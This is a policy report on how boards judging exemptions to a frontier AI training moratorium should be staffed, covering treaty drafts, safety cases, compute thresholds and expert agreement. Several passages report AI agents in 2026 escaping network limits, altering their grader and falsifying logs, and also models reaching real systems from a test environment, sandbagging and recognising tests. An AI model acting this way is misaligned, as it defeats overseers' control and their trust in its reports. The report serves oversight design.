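# Who should judge requests to train frontier AI during a moratorium: the membership, expertise and independence of review boards

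## What is an exemption board, and what has been proposed for AI?

An exemption board is a group that reviews requests to do something a general ban forbids, and either decides them or recommends a decision to someone else. In artificial intelligence (AI), the ban would be a moratorium, an agreement among states to halt AI training runs above a set size or capability. A developer (the company, laboratory or state project that wants to train a model) would need an exemption before starting such a run. No government or international organisation appears to have set up such a board, but researchers and legislators have drafted several schemes in which officials or outside experts would approve, refuse or test large AI systems. These drafts contain fewer ideas than one might expect about who the reviewers should be.

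### Training runs, FLOP and the need for exceptions

A current AI model consists largely of parameters, the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This includes pre-training, the long first phase on a large body of data, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Prompting a finished model is not training, because it changes no parameters. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce one of the world's most capable models.

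Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a three followed by 24 zeros. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

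A moratorium could in principle forbid dangerous capabilities instead of large computations. The four MIRI authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, say they would prefer that. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. They therefore use FLOP as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, though it can give too high or too low an estimate.

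The FLOP proxy misses some dangerous runs because developers keep getting more out of each operation. The MIRI paper cites an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The proxy also catches harmless runs, because the number of operations doesn't show whether a run will produce a medical tool or a general-purpose system. Exceptions can let harmless runs go ahead. The MIRI paper supports continued work on driverless cars, medical technology and other narrow uses, and lists safety evaluations among the activities that might deserve special treatment. Someone then has to judge which requests actually fit these categories.

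### Advising, deciding and inspecting

Judging exemption requests involves three jobs, which discussions of AI oversight often conflate. Advisers study a request and recommend a decision. Deciders grant or refuse the request and are responsible for the result. Inspectors check during the training run that the developer is doing only what the permission allows.

Advising, deciding and inspecting call for different abilities and powers. Advisers must understand a plan for a model that does not yet exist. Deciders need legal authority and some standing with the states affected by the decision. Inspectors need access to buildings, chips and logs. A treaty could give all three jobs to the same people, but its drafters should recognize that an excellent inspector may not be able to judge whether a proposed run is worth its risks. This report is about the people who advise and decide, whatever their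 title. In the MIRI draft, for example, the officials who give final permission are called inspectors.

### The MIRI draft

The MIRI agreement dates from November 2025. MIRI presents it as an illustration and concedes that the political will for it does not exist. The agreement leaves much technical detail to unwritten annexes, but it is still the most complete text available. Its rules for training depend on the size of the run.

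| Type of run | Rule | Whose agreement the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free to proceed | Nobody's |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only | US and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless a carve-out applies | The treaty's technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | The carve-out clause does not mention this limit |

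An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other members. The Council needs consensus for any step it initiates. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) handles day-to-day work, but either Council member can veto its decisions. The Council appoints the CTB's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. The article on the Council lists no grounds for recall. If recall requires consensus, neither government could remove a Director-General alone. Reappointment would then also need both governments' agreement, so a Director-General who wants a second term has reason to keep both satisfied.

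Suppose a French laboratory plans a run of 10^23 FLOP. Before it starts, France must report the run to the CTB and give CTB staff supervised access to the training code and data. The CTB can ask for further documents, and it can refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access. It also decides in advance which small changes the laboratory may make during the run. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the training facility. They check that the code uses only techniques on the CTB's whitelist, and training cannot begin until they have approved it in writing. Either side may withhold approval or demand modifications.

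During the run, the CTB may monitor progress, call for intermediate copies of the model, and order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. Its officials may also test the finished model, mainly to learn whether the treaty's thresholds need revising. These are inspection tasks, carried out after the signatures at the facility have already authorised the run.

The power to refuse is much wider than the whitelist check, which is a fairly narrow technical exercise. Article IV, which governs training, sets no grounds for refusal, no deadline, and no duty to give reasons. France could raise a formal concern, and the government it complained about would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. If that failed, France could ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter. But the Council consists of China and the United States, whose inspectors hold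 the power of refusal, and it acts by consensus, so the government that refused would have to agree to any remedy.

The nearest thing in the draft to an exemption is a carve-out, which can permit runs above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling under CTB oversight. A carve-out can also create a presumption in favour of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The CTB may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe, but either Council member may veto them.

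Much of this clause is unclear. It covers kinds of activity rather than particular requests, so one ruling on "medical technology" might allow many runs that no one examines closely. Read literally, the rule on inspectors' signatures applies to every run above 10^22 FLOP, including those under a carve-out, but the carve-out clause refers only to CTB oversight. "Safe" is not defined, and applicants do not have to show that a run is necessary, meaning that no permitted alternative would serve the same purpose. The clause also does not mention the separate 10^23 limit for existing models, although a large project to retrain a current model for safer behaviour could well reach that limit. As the text stands, there is no board, and an exemption would depend on the judgement of one official and the tolerance of two governments.

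### What the draft contains about reviewers

Articles I to XV, which form the agreement itself, set no qualifications for the Director-General, the CTB's staff or the inspectors. They contain no rules on conflicts of interest, which are ties that could bias a reviewer's judgement or reasonably seem to. Nor do they require recusal (withdrawing from a case because of such a tie) or a cooling-off period between working for a developer and reviewing its plans. Only the Director-General has a fixed term. Inspectors "representing" the United States and China presumably serve for as long as their governments want them to. The Director-General can create new technical divisions, and so could set up an expert panel on exemptions, but could also disband it.

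Other articles do touch on personnel. Every member state sends a representative to the CTB's Research Controls division, which decides what research is permitted. The United States and China provide auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations. When one state demands an inspection of a suspected site in another, both must approve the inspection team's members, and the CTB helps to keep lists of acceptable inspectors. These clauses specify which government supplies a person or must accept one, but not what that person needs to know. An appendix on immediate steps recommends recruiting people for AI monitoring, threat evaluation and safety research, but this is general preparation, not a condition of appointment.

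The omission is defensible. Rules on staff could easily go into an annex, and MIRI points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise left the details of inspections to later agreements between individual states and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But MIRI was willing to be specific about procedure in the same articles, which cap short-notice inspections of suspected sites at 20 per country per year and set response times in hours.

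A more likely explanation is that the draft is designed for two rivals who will each trust only their own people, so it gives each of them a signature and a veto. This is a reasonable way to stop one side from cheating, but it offers much less protection when both governments want a risky run to go ahead, or when neither inspector understands the proposal well enough to see its flaws.

### Other treaty drafts

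*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a more multilateral version of the MIRI text. It proposes an Executive Council of fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states that the full membership elects for two-year terms. Appointing or recalling the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, most other decisions take a simple majority, and no member has a veto. With all fifteen voting, the ten elected states could appoint or remove a Director-General against the wishes of all five permanent members. This makes the Director-General less dependent on any one government, though governments still control appointment and removal.

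Two further proposals give less detail about institutions. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) proposes banning development above a FLOP limit and having states negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which, above a compute threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most such institutes are government bodies, so governments would in practice choose the reviewers.

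### The American proposals of late 2026

None of the recent American proposals would create a moratorium. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the proposals still have to specify who reviews a frontier model, and they differ on this.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In an essay earlier that autumn, Amodei had asked the companies to bring in such evaluators voluntarily. An Anthropic draft bill from October takes a related approach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a second-hand account of Politico's reporting. Independent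 evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would put government evaluators inside the companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could then block a model's release. One of the sponsors, Celeste Maloy, describes the aim as "an outside set of eyes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead have independent verification organisations do the testing, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues also note that a White House group called the SI Force has, without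 Congress, given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The American reviewer might be a civil servant, a member of an independent organisation, or an auditor paid by the developer. In each case, the power to block a model under the bills stays with one national government, which deals with companies under its own laws. A treaty board would regularly face requests from a rival state's developers, and the applicant's government might be represented on the board.

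The timing also differs. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would test models before deployment, and approval under the MONITOR Act comes before release, so reviewers in both cases would have a trained model to examine. A board deciding whether training may begin has only the developer's plan, perhaps some results from smaller runs, and its members' ability to judge what the plan is likely to produce.

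## What must reviewers judge before a training run starts?

An exemption board must judge whether each proposed training run is safe enough and whether it is necessary. Training a harmless model that duplicates an existing one is safe but unnecessary, while a model that would greatly speed up vaccine research might still be too dangerous to train. If the board combines these judgments into one verdict, it can easily excuse weak precautions because the purpose is worthy. It should make the two judgments separately and refuse any request that fails either.

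Reviewers must judge whether the training run is safe and whether it is necessary, and both judgments are forecasts about a model that does not exist yet. Safety depends on what the model will be able to do and how it will behave after training. Necessity depends on how much good the model will do, and on whether something the moratorium already allows, such as a smaller model or ordinary software, would do nearly as well.

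Suppose a medical research institute wants to train a model that reads scientific papers, proposes targets for new drugs and suggests experiments. The model would have 2 × 10^11 (200 billion) parameters and would train on 1.5 × 10^13 (15 trillion) tokens, the word fragments into which engineers split text. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of pre-training at six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six go on processing the token and four on working out how to adjust the parameter. The run therefore needs

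6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 18 times the 10^24 ceiling in the MIRI draft, and about six times what DeepSeek-V3 took. The institute needs an exemption.

The institute's arguments for necessity and safety are in tension. To show necessity, it must argue that the model will do things no permitted model can do. To show safety, it will be tempted to argue that the model won't be capable enough to cause serious harm. But much of the knowledge that helps a chemist design a medicine also helps someone design a poison, so reviewers should check that the institute predicts the same capabilities in both arguments. The MIRI draft leaves out necessity, but there is a precedent for judging it in the critical-use criteria for methyl bromide, a pesticide that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer.

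### How a safety case works

Reviewers can judge safety from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

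Their worked sketch concerns a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer's central claim is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, which researchers call an inability argument. The developer divides this into narrower claims, each about one dangerous capability, and supports them with test results, reports from outside experts who attacked the system, and forecasts of how much users might later improve its capabilities. The scope sets out who may use the model and how much later improvement the case allows for. If the model improves more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

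A safety case differs from a collection of test results because it includes arguments about what the results show. If a model fails most questions in an exam on dangerous chemistry, the developer still has to argue that the exam covers what an attacker would need to know, that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. A reviewer can challenge each of these claims separately.

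Buhl and colleagues use the release of a finished model as their main example, but add that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. At that stage, an inability argument can't draw on tests of the actual model, though the institute can train smaller models of the same design and extrapolate from them. It has much better evidence about the data, the building, the network, the monitoring software and the people who can stop the run, because these all exist, or could exist, before training begins. A pre-training safety case should therefore show that the precautions would hold even if the forecast of the model's abilities is too low.

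The developer also has to decide what "the system" includes. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes how safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for. A boundary that is too tight leaves nobody responsible for some risks, while one that is too wide makes the developer answer for things it cannot control. For example, the institute might rent its chips from a cloud company, and would have to say whether that company's staff fall inside the boundary. Long adds that safety engineers usually consider harm from intended use and leave out deliberate attack. This makes the traditional method a poor fit for a model that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal.

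Safety cases have a long history, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work, though practitioners mostly believe they do. Critics in other industries argue that a good safety case is so hard to write and review that the document can create false confidence.

### What safety engineers find missing in AI safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. British regulators formally introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965. In that tradition, engineers start writing the case when they start designing the system and keep revising it until they take the system out of service. AI developers tend to write theirs after building the model, to justify releasing it.

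Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety cases with those for aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence for that. They argue that AI safety cases rely too heavily on testers' failure to find dangerous behaviour in the finished model. Some cases also leave out the argument linking evidence to claims. One published template, for example, cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. The likely result is what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision that someone has already made.

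An exemption board would avoid part of this problem by asking for the safety case before training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", which other researchers have proposed, because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at the next. A board that approved pre-training and then stopped reviewing the model would repeat the mistake. The institute's safety case should also cover reinforcement learning, use by the institute's own staff, storage and eventual deletion, and the board needs the power to reopen its decision at each of these stages.

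Westover (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements. Under commercial and political pressure they would tend to approve requests, and companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Without a clear standard, reviewers might also treat some developers more favourably than others. A safety case for releasing a model can also leave out the risk that a rival steals the methods behind it.

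Westover criticises a scheme in which development continues unless auditors object. Under a moratorium, a training run is forbidden unless the board approves it. If nobody can write a convincing case for a dangerous model, a board that takes its burden of proof seriously will refuse most large requests, which is roughly the purpose of a moratorium. Westover favours trying for an international ban until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely. But the warning about pressure still applies to a board, particularly when the applicant promises a cancer drug.

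### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The nearest thing to current practice comes from a developer, OpenAI. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. AISI, the British government's testing body, likewise reports in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

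The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in detail. The document must cover three technical areas:

- Alignment training, meaning the steps that make the model pursue what its developers intend. Staff and software review the training data. They also look for flawed reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns its rewards, so that it cannot score well by cheating. They track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour accordingly.
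- Containment, which limits what the model can reach. The developer protects both the closed environment where the model runs and the computers around it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring, which should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

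Once the document is complete, another staff member looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The proposal leaves open whether the dissenter must come from outside that team, which considerably affects how useful the report is. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as the company's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors must get enough access to check its contents. If a problem that undermines the case is discovered, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

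A board could also usefully adopt the requirement in IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that the developer be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data for another model or grading another model's answers. Otherwise the model's faults could pass to other models and persist after its own training run ends.

OpenAI has also delayed a run for safety reasons. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold during smaller-scale training and evaluation. A board could require the same sequence from an applicant.

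The guidelines have some gaps as a template for an exemption board. They cover reinforcement learning, which usually starts from a pre-trained model that the company can test, but the board would have to decide before there was a model to test. The guidelines include no test of whether the model is needed, since a company that wants to train a model has already decided that it is worth having. The leaders with vetoes also all work for the developer.

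The person who writes the developer's dissenting report presumably works for the developer. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure of the rules. This is one side of a dispute, but staff who fear for their jobs are unlikely to write a blunt dissenting report. A board could read the developer's dissenting report and also commission one from someone the developer cannot dismiss.

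### Why compute is a weak guide to danger

A training run's size is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be, though judging requests by size would be much simpler. The institute's figure of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP is firm, or nearly so, and inspectors could check it against the number of chips and how long they run.

Anthropic published some of the best evidence for this in December 2026. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and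 many took far fewer. The institute's run is about a fifth of that figure. A skilled team might therefore get something close to a leading general-purpose model from a run of this size, even one labelled as medical, while a less skilled team could get a mediocre model from the same compute.

The disclosure worried some supporters of compute limits. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and suggested that computing clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that because the figure describes only "most" models, the strongest ones could have used more than 10^26.

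Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. It still looks like a better measure than FLOP, because it reflects the developer's skill as well as the size of the run. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

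Kaplan raises two other problems with a limit on loss. Developers could adjust their training to worsen the loss figure without making the model less capable, with almost no drawback for themselves. They would also have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A FLOP limit at least counts reinforcement learning, but it counts an operation in a badly designed environment the same as any other.

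Kaplan would add three measures to loss: the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two can't be measured until the model is trained, so before a run a board could only estimate them from earlier or smaller models. Such estimates can be badly wrong. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Since early 2026, the logarithm of the company's loss measure has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, so an improvement that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks. A reviewer who had extended the old trend in January would soon have been far off.

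Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, and a FLOP threshold is a reasonable way to decide which runs need an exemption. But the FLOP count is little help to the board in deciding whether to grant one.

### The medical request, question by question

The institute's application would have to answer at least the following questions, which no single profession is equipped to judge.

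| Subject | What the board must ask | What it can check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What share of the 15 trillion tokens is medical? Which harmful material will the institute remove? | Samples of the data and the rules for filtering it |
| Reinforcement learning | Which tasks will the model practise, how will the institute score them, and how much computation will this add? | The list of tasks, and trials with a smaller model |
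| Containment | What could the model reach if it tried to leave its environment? | Attacks on the facility, using people and existing models |
| Monitoring | Who sees an alert, and how quickly must they act? | Drills with planted misbehaviour |
| Security of the weights (the trained parameters) | Who could copy the model, including employees and foreign states? | Access lists and independent break-in tests |
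| Stopping conditions | Which results pause or end the run, who gives the order, and what happens to the unfinished model? | Written thresholds and a timed shutdown |
| Smaller alternatives | Could a permitted model do the job? | That model's results on the same medical tasks |

The data question alone might decide the case. If only a small part of the 15 trillion tokens is medical, the institute is asking to train a general-purpose model that knows a lot of medicine. The board would then have to ask why medical research needs a model that can also write software or plan a long project. The institute should have to explain this, and it may have a good answer, since general reasoning probably helps with science.

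The application is incomplete because it does not specify the reinforcement learning stage. The 1.8 × 10^25 figure comes from the rule of six, which covers only pre-training, and reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability. The board should either refuse to rule until the institute specifies that stage, or permit pre-training alone and require a second application before reinforcement learning begins. Reviewers could then test the pre-trained model before ruling on the second application, but the institute would already have spent most of its money, and the board would face intense pressure to let it finish.

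Reviewers can measure some safeguards against a fixed number. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A board could set a similar limit and watch the institute meet it. It is much harder to specify which abilities or behaviour should trigger the order. Those thresholds have to be in writing before the run, because a team months into an expensive project will find reasons to explain away a worrying result.

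The board would lose its easiest chance to stop the run when training crossed the 10^24 ceiling. At 1.2 × 10^12 operations per token, that would happen after about 830 billion tokens, less than 6% of the way through. Under rules like MIRI's, the institute could seek ordinary approval to train up to that point and bring the results to the board. But a large model trained on so little of its data is a poor guide to the finished one.

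A smaller model trained to completion would be more informative. If the institute cut both parameters and tokens a little over fourfold, it could train a 47-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens. This would take about 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ceiling. It could also take an existing model with the full 200 billion parameters and train it further on about 80 billion tokens of medical text, staying within MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. If either model did nearly as well as the institute needs, the large run would fail the necessity test. If both fell well short, the board would have a better reason to consider the request, and some measurements to put in the safety case.

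Even this comparison depends on reinforcement learning. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 suggests that a smaller model might make up much of the difference with enough reinforcement learning on medical tasks. That weakens the institute's claim that it needs a run 18 times over the limit, but it also means the permitted alternative would need its own careful safety review.

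## Which kinds of expertise does the board need?

The medical institute's application raises questions from about ten fields about what the training run will produce, whether the institute can contain the result, and whether medicine needs it. A board that lacks an expert in one of these fields will probably still reach a decision, because the institute will have supplied an answer that no member knows enough to dispute.

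### Predicting the model

The board needs engineers who have carried out large training runs. They would notice at once that the institute had left out reinforcement learning, and they would know which parts of a plan tend to change after a run starts. They can also judge whether a small trial resembles the full run closely enough to predict it. Without them, the board might approve a plan that bears little resemblance to what the institute ends up training.

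Alignment researchers and interpretability researchers (who examine a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour) are the most likely to notice when a model does well on a test for a bad reason. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions, altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI has many skilled staff, so a board with nobody trained to interpret such signs would presumably do worse.

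The board needs evaluation scientists and statisticians to judge how much a set of test scores proves. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. An applicant's eight good results may therefore be closer to three pieces of evidence, but a board without this expertise would tend to count them as eight. The same statistical methods can also catch crude cases of a model deliberately underperforming.

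### Containing it

The board needs computer security specialists even when the developer's own security reviewers are satisfied. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had modelled the likely threats, put the design through a security review and had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models still broke in when tested with their cyber safeguards switched off. A good security specialist would have asked for an attack on the network, preferably by the strongest model available, whereas a board member from another field would probably have accepted the design review as proof that the network was secure.

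The testing environment needs the same scrutiny. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

Biosecurity specialists know which information would help someone make a biological weapon and which is already in textbooks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how this knowledge can matter late in development. SecureBio, an independent testing group, gave the model requests about evading biological screening. With the separate filtering software turned off, an early version rarely refused, unlike previous models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the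 full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters protected users, but they would not have stopped an employee or thief with access to the bare model.

For the medical institute's request, a biosecurity specialist would start with the training data. A drug-discovery model needs some toxicology data, and the board has to decide how much to allow. A pharmacologist might not notice the danger of including too much, while a security engineer might want to remove much of the useful data.

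Safety-assurance engineers from nuclear power or aviation would bring the habit of checking how each piece of evidence supports each claim, a step that Feakins and colleagues found missing from some AI safety cases. They would also check whether two safeguards could fail for the same reason, for example because a monitoring system runs on the computers it is supposed to watch. Without these engineers, the board could have an expert for every part of the safety case but nobody checking that the parts fit together.

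### Judging the need

Pharmacologists and clinicians can judge whether a smaller model's suggestions are good enough for the institute's purpose, and whether drug research is short of ideas in the first place. If the real delay is in clinical trials, a better source of ideas may save few lives. Without specialists in the field the model is meant to serve, the board has only the applicant's account of these questions. But many such specialists would like to use the model, so a board made up only of them may be too enthusiastic about it.

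Economists can compare the training run with other uses of the same money and estimate when the benefits would arrive. A board without an economist could easily confuse a capable model with a useful one. Lawyers turn the board's conditions into enforceable wording. If a permit requires the institute to pause on "worrying results", the institute will in practice decide which results are worrying. Lawyers should also notice when the board treats similar applicants differently.

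### How often do experts agree?

Even the right specialists may disagree about a plan. The best evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measured how well people judge AI safety research in order to assess how well AI models do. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for safety projects. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had discussed the proposal separately.

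Before discussion, the researchers agreed with these outsiders 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the researcher reported strong confidence in a judgement made after discussion. Those judgements made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. The estimate is rough because it combines scores from different people for the many pairs where no single outsider had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one outsider had scored both, agreement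 was 83%.

The 77% therefore applies only to the clearest comparisons. A board must also judge requests its members feel unsure about, and in this experiment the unsure experts agreed with their colleagues about as often as chance would predict. Agreement also doesn't show that anyone was right, because nobody knows which projects would have turned out best.

There are also good reasons to expect a board to do better. The researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion on each batch of 15 proposals. That is about ten minutes per proposal, which a reader on LessWrong thought too little for a considered opinion. They were also ranking four-month research projects, some outside their specialities. A board would have weeks, could demand further experiments, and would judge a safety case against a standard instead of choosing between two ideas.

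The causes of disagreement are more useful to a board than the percentages. Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions and sorted the causes as follows:

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What a board could do |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Ask for an experiment, or for a specialist in that technique |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Agree the criteria before the case arrives |
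| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Allow more time, and have members restate the plan to the applicant |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Include two people from the same field |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Send the application back |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% | State the question more precisely |
| Other | 19% | |

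About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, and a well-run board could reduce all three. But more technical knowledge would not necessarily settle the disagreements about weights.

Experts outside AI safety have similar trouble judging research proposals. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience each judged the same 60 pairs of proposals, with one proposal in each pair from a published paper and the other from a model. All three agreed between 5% and 12% of the time. Three people choosing at random among "better", "worse" and "equal" would all agree about 11% of the time.

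AI models can't yet take the experts' place. The best model in *TASTE*, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, narrowly above chance, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 60% only at its highest reasoning setting, and its score fell to 48% at low effort. The comparison with researchers is a little unfair because the models did not discuss their answers, and one of the *TASTE* authors granted on LessWrong that it would be more accurate to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

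In the same discussion, a *TASTE* author predicted that models will get much better at judging research that a clear measurement can settle, because developers will build benchmarks for such research and tune their models to them. If that happens, a board could reasonably use a model to plan the comparison between the institute's large run and a smaller permitted one, but it should not ask the model whether the large run is worth its risks.

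### The record of AI forecasters

Every safety case submitted before training depends on a forecast, and recent AI forecasts have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by type of forecaster. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that when they said something would happen within six months, it would have worked well to assume six to 18 months.

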